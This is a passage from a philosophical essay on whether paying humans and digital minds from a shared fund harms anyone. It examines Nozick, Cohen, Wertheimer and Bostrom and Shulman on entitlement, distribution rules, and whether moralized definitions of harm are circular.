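Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively support such a claim in some cases. They propose that nobody should use an AI for work without its informed consent if it can give consent. They also suggest that precursors to very powerful AI may be due compensation if they turn out well and greatly benefit others. The digital minds in the fund example produce a third of this year's yield, which is at least the relevant kind of benefit, but nothing in the example indicates that they are precursors to more powerful AI.

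There is also a serious case that leaving the fund's digital minds out of the forecast is no injustice. Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge considerable disagreement about what makes a system conscious and what gives it moral status. If these digital minds have no interests that matter, they are equipment, and the forecast can't wrong them. Even if they do matter, they may have no use for money. An engineer could design a mind that enjoys the work and wants only to continue, and Bostrom and Shulman don't think giving an AI specific motives is wrong in general. Such a mind might have a claim to electricity and decent treatment but not to a share of the yield.

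Someone who thinks digital minds should be paid could answer that a mind's contentment with working for nothing proves little if its makers chose that trait to save on wages. Bostrom and Shulman themselves warn that consent isn't a reliable safeguard when someone has engineered it. They add that a very compliant mind could copy itself until there was an enormous exploited underclass. But this answer shows only that a mind's willingness to work for nothing doesn't settle whether leaving it unpaid is unjust. Someone who says the forecast rests on an injustice still has to explain what the digital minds would do with the money, or why they have a claim to it anyway.

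Zimmerman's account suggests a way to look for the defect without first settling on a fair wage. Suppose another employer would pay each digital mind 20 units, but the trustees control the only computers on which these minds can run and refuse to transfer them. The forecast of 150 then depends on the trustees blocking a better alternative, as A does on the island. The humans would lose money if the trustees let the digital minds go, but that loss wouldn't make it unfeasible. If no other employer wants the digital minds and the trustees block nothing, the trustees are more like B. They may still be exploiting the digital minds, but Zimmerman would not call that coercion.

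How we should correct the forecast depends on the injustice it rests on. If the digital minds are wronged because they never agreed to work, we have to remove their work from the forecast, and each human would have received 100 units. If they are wronged only because they aren't paid, we keep their work in the forecast and subtract the pay. With pay of *p* units for each digital mind, each human would have received (1,500 − 15*p*) ÷ 10, or 150 − 1.5*p*, units.

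| Pay due to each digital mind | Corrected forecast for each human | Actual payment of 120 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 150 | 30 below |
| 10 | 135 | 15 below |
| 20 | 120 | Equal |
| 30 | 105 | 15 above |

Humans may have a complaint even if the forecast was unjust. If the digital minds were owed only 10 units each, the trustees gave them too much, and each human received 15 units less than under a just forecast. If they were owed 20, the humans' whole shortfall of 30 came from the assumption of unpaid work. Choosing a value for *p* requires a rule about what people and digital minds are owed.

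### When two groups draw on one sum

Nozick's preference rule does not let us avoid choosing such a rule. He designed it for one person who receives a proposal from another, and it does not work when two groups receive parts of the same sum.

Suppose morality requires equal shares, which are 1,500 ÷ 25, or 60 units each. The humans prefer the predicted payment as their baseline because it gives them 150 each, while the digital minds prefer the morally required payment because they are predicted to receive 0. If each group uses the baseline it prefers, the humans need 10 × 150 = 1,500 units and the digital minds need 15 × 60 = 900. The total is 2,400, but the fund has only 1,500.

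At least 900 units of shortfall must therefore fall on somebody, whatever the trustees do.

| Division | Each human | Each digital mind | Humans' total shortfall | Digital minds' total shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything to humans | 150 | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Actual payment | 120 | 20 | 300 | 600 |
| Equal shares | 60 | 60 | 900 | 0 |

Every division leaves someone below their baseline, so every division harms someone. That fact doesn't help the trustees choose one. A constraint against harming anyone wouldn't help either, because it would forbid every division.

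The two baselines also come from incompatible arrangements. The humans' baseline of 150 is what they would get if the digital minds got nothing, while the digital minds' baseline of 60 is what they would get if everyone got the same. When there is only one recipient, letting her choose the better of two baselines takes nothing from anyone else. Here, letting the humans choose theirs uses up the whole fund and leaves nothing for the digital minds.

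This suggests a joint feasibility test, in which the baselines used for all claimants must add up to no more than the sum available. The test is a new application to shared resources. Nozick, Gorr and Zimmerman were not writing about how to divide a fund, and none of them proposes it.

| Baseline for each human | Baseline for each digital mind | Total | Payable out of 1,500? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
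| 150 | 60 | 2,400 | No, 900 too much |
| 150 | 0 | 1,500 | Yes, exactly |
| 60 | 60 | 1,500 | Yes, exactly |
| 100 | 20 | 1,300 | Yes, with 200 left over |

If the total equals the sum available, exactly one division leaves nobody below their baseline. If the total is smaller, as in the last row, the trustees can distribute the remainder in many ways without harming anyone, so they need some other reason to choose one.

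The forecast passes the test, since 150 for each human and 0 for each digital mind adds up to 1,500. But an unjust arrangement can pass too, just as a slave owner's accounts may balance, so the test can't replace the check for injustice. It does prevent people from combining the most favourable parts of different arrangements and then treating the unavoidable shortfall as evidence against whichever division they dislike.

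Bankruptcy may look like a counterexample, but creditors must prove their debts before they are paid, and the humans have only a forecast. When a firm with 1,500 units owes its creditors 2,400, each has a valid claim to the full amount she is owed, and the law often scales down claims of equal rank in proportion. Doing the same with the fund would give each human 93.75 units and each digital mind 37.5. But a creditor can't increase her portion by expecting more. If a forecast counted as a debt, a forecast of 200 would give the humans a larger portion of the same fund. To keep 150 as a baseline alongside a claim of 60 for each digital mind, a human would need something like a binding promise from the trustees to pay her that amount.

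## Setting the baseline by what is owed

If a human can show that the trustees promised her 150 units, she no longer needs the forecast, because she can say they owed her the money. Alan Wertheimer built a theory of coercion on claims of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on coercion treats his 1987 book as the standard starting point for later work.

### Wertheimer's two-part theory

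Under the first part of the theory, a proposal is a threat if the person making it indicates that he will make the recipient worse off than she ought to be if she refuses. Wertheimer thought this usually depends on whether he is proposing to violate her rights. In the drowning case, A will rescue B only for $10,000. *Coercion and coercive offers* explains that if A has a duty to rescue B, then B ought to be rescued for free, so A is threatening to leave him worse off than he ought to be. If A has no such duty, perhaps because the rescue would put A's own life at risk, his proposal is an offer.

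The second part determines whether a threat coerces. Some threats are wrongful but trivial, such as a threat to keep a borrowed pencil unless its owner signs away her house. Wertheimer therefore requires that the recipient have no reasonable choice but to give in. This also takes a moral judgement, since what is reasonable depends on what the person making the threat demands. Someone threatened with a beating may have no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, but refusing would probably be a reasonable choice if she were told to commit a murder.

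Wertheimer drew much of this from American law on contracts, plea bargains, blackmail and consent to searches. He also denied that "coercion" has one meaning for all purposes. The facts that make a confession invalid, for example, may not be enough to excuse someone for a crime.

### From threats to harm

Only the first part, the comparison with what a person ought to have, carries over to sharing resources. The second part is about choosing under pressure, and the humans in the fund example have no choice to make. On this view, someone who receives less than her default share is harmed only if somebody owed her that share.

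Wertheimer wrote about coercion, so applying his test to harm needs a separate argument. Joseph Raz provides one with his view that we can harm a person by leaving him worse off than he should be. In the passage Tahzib quotes, Raz's example is a government with a duty to give its citizens an adequate range of valuable options in life. If it fails in this duty, it harms them, even if they never had the options.

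Ordinary competition is another reason to define harm this way. Suppose a new bakery halves the income of the one across the street. The older baker has less than before, less than she expected and less than she would have had otherwise, so she is worse off by nearly every empirical baseline. Yet hardly anyone thinks that a constraint against harming forbids opening a bakery. A natural explanation is that the older baker had no right to her customers. If the newcomer had instead burned down her shop, which she did have a right to, the same loss of income would have been a harm.

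Political philosophers face the same problem with John Stuart Mill's harm principle, under which the state may coerce people only to prevent harm to others. In *The harm principle*, Holtug (2002) points out that the principle won't protect liberty if every negative effect counts as harm. One response is to count only rights violations as harm, a reading of Mill that *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* attributes to the political theorist Mark Tunick. Holtug argues that none of the conceptions of harm he considers makes the principle plausible.

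There are also good reasons against the definition. People seem to be harmed when they lose things they had no right to. Suppose a family has squatted in a house for years, and the owner takes it back, so they have to sleep in their car. It would be strange to tell them that losing their home didn't harm them because the house was never theirs. Lightning also harms people without violating anyone's rights.

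Justified acts raise a similar problem. A prisoner serving a fair sentence gets what he is due, so by this definition the sentence doesn't harm him. But most people think punishment needs a strong justification because it harms the person punished. Moralized theories of coercion have the same problem with law enforcement, which seems to coerce people even when it wrongs nobody.

These cases show that the definition doesn't fit everything we call harm. They are weaker objections to the narrower claim that a shortfall in resources counts under the constraint against harming only if somebody owed the missing amount. Someone who accepts the narrower claim can say that the eviction harms the family in the ordinary sense and still deny that the owner broke the constraint. Wertheimer's remark about confessions supports this kind of distinction, since a word can need different tests for different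 purposes. The narrower claim may still be circular.

### Five rules for the fund

We cannot apply either version of the claim to the fund until we know what the trustees owe each human. Philosophers have defended several rules that could settle this, and they differ on who is owed something and how much.

| Rule | Owed to each human | Actual payment of 120 | Owed to each digital mind | Actual payment of 20 |
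| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Historical entitlement | Depends on the fund's history | Unknown | Depends on the fund's history | Unknown |
| Human joint ownership | 150 | 30 below | 0 | 20 above |
| Own product | 100 | 20 above | About 33 | About 13 below |
| Equal shares | 60 | 60 above | 60 | 40 below |
| Guaranteed minimum | 50 | 70 above | Depends on its needs | Unknown |

Joint ownership is the only one of the four rules giving a figure for humans that implies the trustees harmed humans. If each claimant owns her own product, or if everyone is owed an equal share, the trustees harmed the digital minds instead.

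### What history entitles people to

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick rejected the idea of a default share. On his entitlement theory, a person is entitled to something if she justly acquired it when nobody owned it, received it by a just transfer from someone entitled to it, or got it as redress for an earlier injustice. On this theory, a list of incomes isn't enough to determine what people are owed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* illustrates this with three people whose incomes are 4, 22 and 13. This has the highest total of the three distributions it considers, but the person with 4 may be the slave of the person with 22, who employs the third as an overseer.

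Nozick's best-known argument concerns the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. Nozick starts with whatever distribution the reader thinks is just, and supposes that a million fans each pay Chamberlain 25 cents to watch him play. Chamberlain then has $250,000 more, and the distribution no longer matches the original one. Nozick asks how the result could be unjust if the fans were entitled to their money and chose to spend it this way.

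What the humans are owed from the fund depends on who provided the money and on what terms. If a donor validly gave the ten humans a right to the whole yield, each is owed 150 units. If the donor let the trustees pay whomever they liked, it may be that no human is owed any particular amount.

Some digital minds, but perhaps not all, could be claimants under this rule. Vallentyne (2011), in *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice*, explains that Nozick bases rights on something like the capacity to make autonomous choices. On that view, a digital mind that planned its own life could own property and sell its work, but one that could only feel pleasure and pain could not. Vallentyne objects that Nozick never argues against the alternative view that rights protect interests, under which even infants and other mammals can have rights.

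Any chain of just transfers must begin with someone taking something nobody owned. John Locke allowed this if the person left "enough, and as good" for others, a condition now called the Lockean proviso. In Nozick's version, taking a thing must not leave anyone worse off than if it had remained unowned. Vallentyne stresses that this limit continues to apply after the thing is taken. If every water hole in a desert dries up except one, its owner can't charge whatever he likes, even though he did nothing to cause the drought. By the same reasoning, digital minds that fairly bought most of a region's farmland might still have to compensate humans who could no longer afford food.

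In *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality*, Cohen (1986) argues that Nozick sets the proviso's baseline too low. In his example, two people, A and B, live off land that nobody owns. Suppose each harvests 10 bushels of wheat a year (Cohen uses letters instead of numbers). A then takes all the land and pays B 11 bushels to work on it. A organises the work well enough to raise the total harvest to 30 bushels, and keeps 19. B has more than the 10 bushels he had before, so A has satisfied Nozick's proviso.

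But B could have taken the land first. If he organises as well as A, he would then have had 19 bushels and A 11. Cohen sees no reason why B should have to accept "first come, first served", especially if he held back out of concern for A. A would satisfy the proviso even if B were the only good organiser and did all the planning in return for his 11 bushels.

The same low baseline would protect neither side in a dispute over the fund. If all natural resources had remained unowned, there would probably be no power stations and no fund, so humans could receive very little and still be better off than they would have been. Digital minds would have had no computers to run on, so they could hardly claim to be worse off either.

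Cohen doesn't think raising the baseline solves the problem. He argues that if we compare an economic system with every reasonable alternative, somebody would nearly always have been better off under one of them. Almost every system fails this comparison, so he concludes that we should stop judging systems by it. Without the joint feasibility test, almost every option could likewise fail when we assess harm claims about the fund.

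### If humans jointly own the fund

Cohen also accuses Nozick of assuming, without argument, that the land was originally unowned. If A and B had owned it jointly, A could not have taken any of it without B's agreement, whatever compensation he offered. Cohen compares this to a house owned by two people, where one can't section off a third for himself against the other's will, even if the remainder is worth more than the other's share was before.

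If the ten humans own the fund in this way, they are the only claimants and each is owed 150 units. The trustees therefore gave away the humans' money when they paid 300 units to the digital minds without the humans' consent. Each human has 20 units more than last year, but that does not justify the payment. The humans might have agreed to pay the digital minds, but they were entitled to bargain over the terms.

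This rule is most plausible if the humans paid for the fund and its computers. Even then, owning a business doesn't always mean owning everything its workers produce. The owners of an orchard have to pay the pickers before they divide the profits. If the digital minds are owed wages of 20 units each, the humans are owed only 120 each, as in the corrected forecast.

Someone might instead argue that humans jointly own the whole Earth, and therefore whatever anyone makes from it. Cohen doubts that joint ownership of everything leaves room for real self-ownership, meaning each person's right to control their own body and abilities. People would need everyone's permission to act, because they can do almost nothing without using some part of the world. If humans were the only joint owners, digital minds would be in a worse position still, since they couldn't even think without using human property.

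*Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, Initial Acquisition*, a libertarian reply to Cohen, argues that joint ownership always reduces self-ownership to a formality, while private ownership does so only in what the paper calls Cohen's peculiar case, where there are two people and one owns everything. But a digital mind could easily be in a similar position if one company owned every computer it could run on.

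### Human privilege as a compromise

Shulman and Bostrom consider two ways of defending special privileges for humans. Some contractarian theories, which base morality on agreements between parties with their own interests, might give humans a large share of resources if humans held most of the power. The other defence is that communities may be entitled to favour their own members, as states do when they spend more on their own poor than on poorer foreigners.

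Shulman and Bostrom advise caution about both. People have used similar positions to justify oppressing human groups and abusing animals, and they ask whether discriminating between humans and digital minds would be like racial supremacy. They endorse one useful test, the principle that two beings with the same functionality and conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of.

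Treating digital minds differently isn't necessarily objectionable, because some of them may differ from each other more than a human mind differs from a cat's. But these differences don't justify favouring humans over a digital mind that closely resembles a human one, or over one whose needs matter more. Favouring members of our own community wouldn't reliably favour humans either. Digital minds that work as administrators or personal assistants may have closer ties to us than strangers on the other side of the world do, and the fund's digital minds already work for the humans' benefit.

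Shulman and Bostrom nevertheless think that preserving human property rights and social privileges could be defensible as a "wise practical compromise", whether or not it is the best arrangement in fundamental moral theory. It would hedge against moral error and reduce conflict. They compare it to the common view that societies may protect minorities who are expensive to support. Their examples include the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. Digital minds might also give up very little. If they made the world astronomically rich, Shulman and Bostrom suggest, humans might find 0.01% of all resources at least 90% as desirable as everything.

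This defence is weaker than human joint ownership needs. A good reason to adopt a compromise doesn't show that humans were already owed what it would give them. If the trustees turn down a sensible compromise, a human can call them unwise, but she can't say that they kept something that belonged to her. She could say so once the compromise became law or a binding promise, because she would then have a right to her share.

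### If everyone owns what they produce

Under this rule, anyone who contributes to the yield has a claim to a share of it. The fund would have yielded 1,000 units without the digital minds, so they are owed the other 500, or about 33 each. They received 20 each, so together they are 200 units short. The humans received those 200 units on top of the 1,000 they were owed.

The main support for the rule is self-ownership. Cohen, a critic of Nozick, admits that the idea has considerable appeal even on the left. If eye transplants were easy, many people who want the state to redistribute money would still object to a compulsory lottery in which the losers gave up an eye to someone blind, even though having two good eyes is sheer luck. If we control our own abilities, it may seem to follow that we own what we make with them. Nozick argued that seizing the results of someone's labour amounts to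 seizing hours of their life, and makes whoever does it a part-owner of that person. He was objecting to the redistribution of human earnings, but a digital mind that owned itself could use the same argument against the forecast, in which humans received everything the mind produced.

One objection is that talent is a matter of luck. Cohen reports that the philosophers John Rawls and Ronald Dworkin treat people's abilities, with some exceptions, as resources for society to distribute fairly. If engineers gave a digital mind its abilities, it did even less to earn them than people do to earn theirs.

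It is also hard to work out who produced what. If we take away the digital minds, the yield falls by 500 units. If we take away the fund's money and equipment, it falls by all 1,500, since the digital minds would have nothing to work with. These two contributions add up to 2,000 units, more than the fund has. The rule gives 100 units to each human only because we credited the digital minds with the increase and the humans with everything else. If the humans merely receive payments from a public fund, they may not have produced the other 1,000 units.

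Left-libertarians accept only part of the rule. According to Fried (2015), in *Left Libertarianism*, they believe that people own the products of their labour but have no right to a disproportionate share of the world's external resources. To put this into practice, Vallentyne suggests that a producer keep the value she adds but pay the other members of society the market price of the raw resources she uses.

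Suppose the natural resources used in the digital minds' work would cost 200 units to rent. The digital minds then keep 300 of the 500 units, or 20 each. If the rent goes to the ten humans, each of them is owed 120, and the trustees paid everyone the right amount. If it is split equally among all 25 recipients, each gets another 8 units, so the trustees owed 108 to each human and 28 to each digital mind. So even under a rule based on production, what each recipient is owed depends on who counts as a member of society.

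### If everyone gets an equal share

Here every being with moral status has an equal claim, whether or not it works. Each is owed 60 units, so the humans received twice what they were owed and the digital minds received a third. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism* attributes a version of this rule to Henry George and Hillel Steiner, who held that everyone is entitled to an equally valuable share of natural resources. Nobody made the land or the sunlight, so whoever takes more than an equal share owes the others compensation. This argument supports equal sharing of land better than equal sharing of a fund's yield, which somebody had to produce.

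Opponents object that digital minds would be latecomers to a world that humans have already built up. If two people are stranded on an island together, splitting it equally seems fair. It seems much less fair if one came years earlier and cultivated two-thirds of the island, while leaving the other more than enough to live on. But every newborn human is a latecomer too, and according to the article, latecomers are owed something like an equally good chance to use the world's resources.

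Copying creates a harder problem. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if digital minds multiplied quickly and had an equal claim to a universal basic income, the payment would have to fall below what a human needs to survive. In the fund example, with 90 digital minds instead of 15 and the same yield, each recipient would be owed only 15 units.

Shulman and Bostrom ask what we would do if humans could reproduce as fast as digital minds could be copied. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a machine, societies would probably restrict it, for instance by requiring parents to set aside enough money for each child's needs before creating the child. Similar restrictions on copying digital minds may be acceptable. They would limit the number of new claimants without reducing what existing ones are owed.

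It is also unclear how many claimants a set of copies contains. Shulman and Bostrom note that an exact copy might be a new person or another instance of the original. If the fund's 15 digital minds were copies that counted as one person, there would be 11 claimants, each owed about 136 units, and the humans would be about 16 units short. Whether the trustees harmed the humans therefore depends on whether the copies are separate people.

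Other left-libertarians, including Vallentyne, want to equalise opportunities for well-being instead of resources, so they would give larger shares to those with fewer opportunities. Suppose a digital mind gets as much well-being from one unit as a human gets from ten. For all 25 to have the same well-being, the trustees would have to give each human about 130 units and each digital mind about 13, leaving each human about 10 units short. On this version, being a super-beneficiary reduces a digital mind's claim, whereas on a simple utilitarian view it would justify giving digital minds everything.

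### If everyone gets a guaranteed minimum

Anyone whose life would fall below an acceptable standard without help is a claimant, but different claimants may need different amounts. Suppose each human needs 50 units and each digital mind needs only 2. The trustees then owe 500 units to the humans and 30 to the digital minds. The rule doesn't determine who should get the other 970.

Some libertarians read the Lockean proviso this way, as requiring that everyone have access to an adequate share of natural resources. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on libertarianism, their definitions of "adequate" include enough for well-being and enough to govern one's own life. The philosopher Thomas Pogge proposes a similar minimum based on human rights. Vallentyne notes that a minimum also largely avoids Nozick's complaint about constant interference, because a moderately rich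 society could guarantee everyone a subsistence income without frequent large adjustments.

A minimum protects humans better than equal shares do when digital minds multiply. With a yield of 1,500 units, an equal share drops below 50 units once there are more than 20 digital minds. The trustees could pay the minimum to all ten humans and up to 500 digital minds.

Egalitarians object that a minimum allows too much inequality. If the yield rose to 15,000 units, the trustees could still pay each human 50 without harming anyone. Nozick would object that the money has to come from someone. Suppose the fund would yield 300 units without the digital minds and 800 with them. If everyone owns what they produce, each human is owed 30, and raising all ten to 50 would take 200 of the 500 units that the digital minds produced. On Nozick's view, taking those units without the digital minds' consent would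 wrong them, but if each human is owed at least 50, leaving the humans at 30 would harm them.

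## Testing a moralized baseline for circularity

Suppose a human recipient says that the trustees harmed her by paying her only 120 units, because the ten humans jointly own the fund and were owed 150 each. A trustee might reply that she is arguing in a circle, since she counts as harmed only if the missing 30 units were already hers. This complaint can mean at least three things. She may have defined "harm" and "owed" in terms of each other, she may have included a claim about harm that adds nothing to her argument, or she may have assumed what the trustee denies. An argument can have one of these faults without the others, and each needs a different remedy.

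### A circular definition

1. The trustees harm a human if and only if they pay her less than they owe her.
2. The trustees owe her whatever amount they must pay to avoid harming her.
3. The trustees paid her 120 units.
4. Therefore, the trustees harmed her.

If we put the second premise into the first, we learn only that the trustees harm her when they pay less than the amount that avoids harming her. That is true whether the amount is 50 units or 150, so we can't tell from it whether a payment of 120 harms her. The second premise fails because it defines the debt by the harm that the debt was supposed to help us identify.

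Someone could keep the second premise by defining harm differently. If harming a human means giving her less than she got last year, the trustees owe her 100 units and didn't harm her. The argument is circular only when both premises serve as definitions. People rarely state the circular version this openly. More often, someone asks why humans are owed 150 units and is told that giving them less would harm them.

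### An idle claim about harm

1. The trustees owed each human 150 units and paid her 120.
2. To pay someone less than she is owed is to harm her.
3. Therefore, the trustees harmed each human.
4. It is wrong to harm people.
5. Therefore, the trustees acted wrongly.

Every premise here could be true. But given the definition in the second premise, the fourth means only that it is wrong to pay people less than they are owed, and with that principle we can infer the last line directly from the first. So the fourth premise isn't a separate reason against what the trustees did. A human who complains that they broke an obligation doesn't add a second complaint by saying that they also harmed her.

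### A begged question

1. Each human is owed 150 units.
2. The trustees paid each human 120 units.
3. To pay someone less than she is owed is to harm her.
4. Therefore, the trustees harmed each human.

A trustee who thinks the digital minds are owed wages of 20 units each will reject the first premise, because paying those wages leaves only 120 for each human. The premise may still be true, but it can't settle this dispute because it is the point the two sides disagree about. Whether an argument begs the question depends partly on its audience. An auditor who knows that the humans own the whole yield, but doesn't yet know what the trustees paid them, could learn something from the same four-line argument.

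### Cohen's prisoner

Much of the debate about circularity concerns freedom, not harm. Nozick held that when other people limit my options, my choice is involuntary only if they had no right to act as they did. G. A. Cohen objected that if rights define freedom in this way, a justly imprisoned person has lost no freedom, because the guards who would stop him from leaving have a right to do so.

Bader's *Liberty and justice* sets out such a definition in detail. People are unfree to do something if they have a right to do it and someone violates their rights by preventing them. If they have no right to do it, they are neither free nor unfree but "not-free". The prisoner, who has no right to leave, is therefore not-free to leave. This is consistent, but to find out whether he can walk out, we still have to check whether the door is locked.

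We can construct a similar case for harm. Suppose the digital minds are owed 90 units each. Giving them this takes 1,350 units and leaves 15 for each human, who needs 50 to live. If the trustees give out exactly these amounts, they harm no human on a baseline set only by what is owed, even if all ten starve. A defender could add a guaranteed minimum to what humans are owed, but that would change what is owed without changing the definition of harm.

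Cohen's prisoner shows that the moralized definition of freedom gives a strange verdict, but not that it is circular. The reasoning becomes circular when someone uses that definition to defend the rights it assumes. Bader finds this circularity in Nozick's use of the Wilt Chamberlain case to argue that keeping to a fixed distribution restricts the fans' liberty. On a moralized definition, stopping the fans restricts their liberty only if they have a right to give their money away, and a supporter of the fixed distribution denies that they do. Nozick's argument therefore assumes the entitlements it is meant to defend.

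Bader points out that supporters of any theory of justice can use the same device. Egalitarians can define liberty by the rights that equality leaves people, and then announce that equality never restricts liberty. The same is true of harm. Three of the rules for the fund divide the whole yield, and by its own standard each one's division harms nobody. (The shortfalls are per recipient.)

| Payment to each human and each digital mind | Harmed under joint ownership | Harmed under own product | Harmed under equal shares |
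| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 and 0 | Nobody | Digital minds, by about 33 | Digital minds, by 60 |
| 100 and about 33 | Humans, by 50 | Nobody | Digital minds, by about 27 |
| 60 and 60 | Humans, by 90 | Humans, by 40 | Nobody |

So people who recommend a division because it harms nobody may have told us only that it follows their own rule.

### Stating the entitlement without mentioning harm

A circular definition is the easiest of the three faults to avoid. Suppose the trustees signed a promise to pay each human 150 units. We can find what each human is owed by reading the promise, which need not mention harm. We can then check the accounts and count any shortfall as harm.

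Some entitlements need a more careful check for circularity. Nozick's version of the Lockean proviso uses the words "worse off", which sound like harm, but it isn't circular because the comparison is with what would have happened otherwise. It would be circular if "worse off" meant "worse off than they ought to be". It would also be circular to hold that humans' only basic right is the right not to be harmed, and then define harm in terms of their rights.

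Wertheimer had a way of arguing for entitlements without assuming harm. Gauthier's *Just Bargains* describes his example of an employer who offers an applicant a job only if she has sex with him. Wertheimer held that she has a right to better terms because allowing such proposals would generally be bad for people looking for work. If they were forbidden, employers would still need staff and would probably offer jobs without this condition. We could also argue about the fund from the consequences of a general practice, by asking which rule for paying humans and digital minds would have the best results for both. This would avoid circularity as long as we measured those results by well-being and not by whether everyone received what they were owed.

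An entitlement stated without circularity may still beg the question, and Gauthier accuses Wertheimer of this in another case. A child will die without expensive surgery that the state refuses to fund, and a millionaire offers to pay if the mother becomes his mistress. Wertheimer thought the offer was exploitative and probably immoral but not coercive, since the millionaire has no duty to pay for the surgery. He compared the mother to a patient with gangrene who must agree to an amputation or die. Like the mother, the patient has no reasonable alternative, but nobody would say the surgeon coerces the patient.

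Gauthier replies that the patient can't keep her leg because of physical facts, while the mother can't get free surgery because of a policy. If the mother had a right to health care for her child, she would not need the millionaire. Gauthier objects that Wertheimer "simply assumes" there is no such right.

The objection is good against treating the mother's situation as a neutral starting point. It is weaker against Wertheimer's verdict on the millionaire, because a right to health care would normally be a right against the state. Similarly, even if the fund's trustees are right that, after wages, they owe each human only 120 units, a government might owe her another 30 from taxes. A moralized baseline therefore has to specify who owes the money as well as how much.

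### What a claim about harm is for

Showing that the entitlement is independent doesn't answer the charge that the concept of harm is idle. If anything, it strengthens the charge, because we seem to need the concept less when we can establish the debt without it. Zimmerman (2002), in *Taking liberties*, makes a related criticism of theories that build morality into the definitions of freedom and coercion. He argues that this makes freedom and coercion "derivative", with no moral weight of their own. Wright, in *How to Do Away with Coercion in the Law*, goes further and argues that lawyers have no reasonably definite idea of coercion and don't need one. By similar reasoning, the trustees could stop discussing harm and just ask who is owed what.

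The legal scholar Mitchell Berman has the best-known reply, which starts from the purpose of a coercion claim. Berman (2012), in *Coercion, Compulsion, and the ACA*, distinguishes coercion, which is a wrong, from compulsion, which is an excuse. In one example, a law student with large debts accepts her only job offer, from a firm whose clients she strongly objects to. If someone accuses her of betraying her principles, she can say that she had no choice, even though nobody coerced her. In another, a thug coerces a man into handing over a briefcase containing most of his family's savings by threatening him with moderate violence. The man can't tell his wife that he was compelled to give it up, because he should have resisted or run.

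If the job of "coercion" is to pick out a kind of wrong, we should expect its definition to contain moral premises. Two cases from Wertheimer, which Garnett (2018), in *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad*, retells, support this. A private pharmacist charges a customer a fair price of $50 for medicine she urgently needs. A publicly funded pharmacist, who is required to dispense the medicine for free, demands $50 before handing it over. Both customers need the medicine equally and pay the same amount, but only the second seems entitled to get her money back on the ground that she was coerced. The obvious explanation is that she had a right to the medicine without paying. (Garnett accepts a moralized account for wrongs of this sort, but thinks "coercion" also has a use in describing how badly someone's life is going.)

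"Harm" could also serve to pick out the losses that a constraint against harming forbids. It would then make sense for its definition to mention what people are owed, since otherwise the constraint might forbid opening a second bakery. But this defence achieves little. Trespass, another concept defined by rights, is useful because the law attaches particular remedies to it. We still can't prove that a farmer owns a field by pointing out that other people trespass on it. Likewise, a moralized idea of harm can help us sort complaints once we know what people are owed, but it can't show that they are owed it. Bader accepts a similar limit for moralized freedom, which he thinks is still useful for classification.

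Berman also shows that the moral premise need not be a right to the payment itself. He argues that a government may be free to withhold a benefit, but not in order to punish someone for exercising a right. He therefore rejects the defence that Congress's threat to withdraw Medicaid money couldn't be coercive because the states weren't entitled to the money.

Suppose the trustees owe no human any particular sum, but cut one human's payment from 120 units to 90 because she criticised them in public. They have wronged her, although she had no right to 120. Her baseline is 120 because the trustees would have paid her that much without the improper motive. The argument is not circular, because the amount comes from a prediction and the moral premise is that the motive was improper.

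Another criticism is that the entitlement explains too little. Berman thinks a proposal is typically coercive because the act it threatens would be wrong, and Anderson, in *On the Immorality of Threatening*, finds a similar idea in Wertheimer's theory. Anderson argues that the wrongness of the threatened act doesn't explain what is wrong with threats. Someone who says "I'm going to attack you" without meaning it may be guilty of assault. Someone who falsely warns you that a neighbour is going to attack you has told a serious lie but probably hasn't committed assault. Neither attack will happen and both would be equally wrong, so the wrongness of an attack can't account for the difference. In Anderson's view, the person making the threat uses his power over his victim, which often depends on what others like him have done before.

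An unpaid debt can also explain too little about a harm, although Anderson was not writing about resources. Suppose the trustees owed two humans 150 units each and gave them 120 each. One has savings and barely notices, while the other can't pay her rent and loses her home. The trustees broke the same obligation to both by the same amount. If they harmed the second more, something besides the debt must explain the difference.

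### What the size of the loss can add

In *On the Moral Objection to Coercion*, White gives two cases in which the smaller harm is the more serious wrong. A supervisor may threaten to fire an employee if he doesn't hand in his reports by the end of the day. She may not threaten to slash his tyres, even if he would much rather lose his tyres than his job. White uses the cases to show that it matters whether the supervisor has a right to do what she threatens. They also show that we can't infer how much someone lost from the fact that he was wronged, or whether he was wronged from how much he lost.

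This suggests that a claim about harm can matter even after we have settled who is owed what. The debt would establish that a human has a complaint, and the harm would help determine how serious the complaint is and what should be done about it. If the human who missed her rent also had to pay 12 units in late fees, repaying the missing 30 would settle the original debt but not cover her whole loss of 42. The harm might also affect how strict the constraint is. Perhaps the trustees may delay the first human's money to deal with an emergency elsewhere, but not when the delay will make someone homeless.

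All this depends on measuring harm by something other than the debt. If "harm" just means the gap between what a human received and what she was owed, the trustees harmed both humans by 30 units, and the claim again adds nothing. To avoid this, we could define harm so that the trustees harm someone if they pay her less than they owe her and her life goes worse than if they had paid in full. The size of the harm is how much worse her life goes.

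That definition can distinguish harming from wronging. Suppose the trustees owe a digital mind 20 units and pay it 5, but it has no use for money, so its life goes just as well either way. They have wronged it without harming it. The same could be true of a very rich human.

### Can a definition be too obvious?

In *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, Johansson and Risberg respond to similar objections to a definition that says nothing about rights. They hold that for an event to harm someone is for it to adversely affect her well-being. One objection is that this is circular, because "adversely affects her well-being" is just another way of saying "harms her". They reply that if the two phrases mean the same thing, that counts in favour of the analysis. They also deny that "adversely affects" is just another term for "harms", since a bad revision, for example, can adversely affect a poem even though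 poems can't be harmed.

A related objection is that their definition is too obvious to be informative. They answer that it rules out the leading accounts of harm. Suppose the Joker sprays tear gas into one of Batman's eyes, and would otherwise have sprayed it into both. Batman would have been even worse off without the act, so the counterfactual comparative account implies that the act didn't harm him. But the gas clearly affects him badly, so the act did harm him on their definition.

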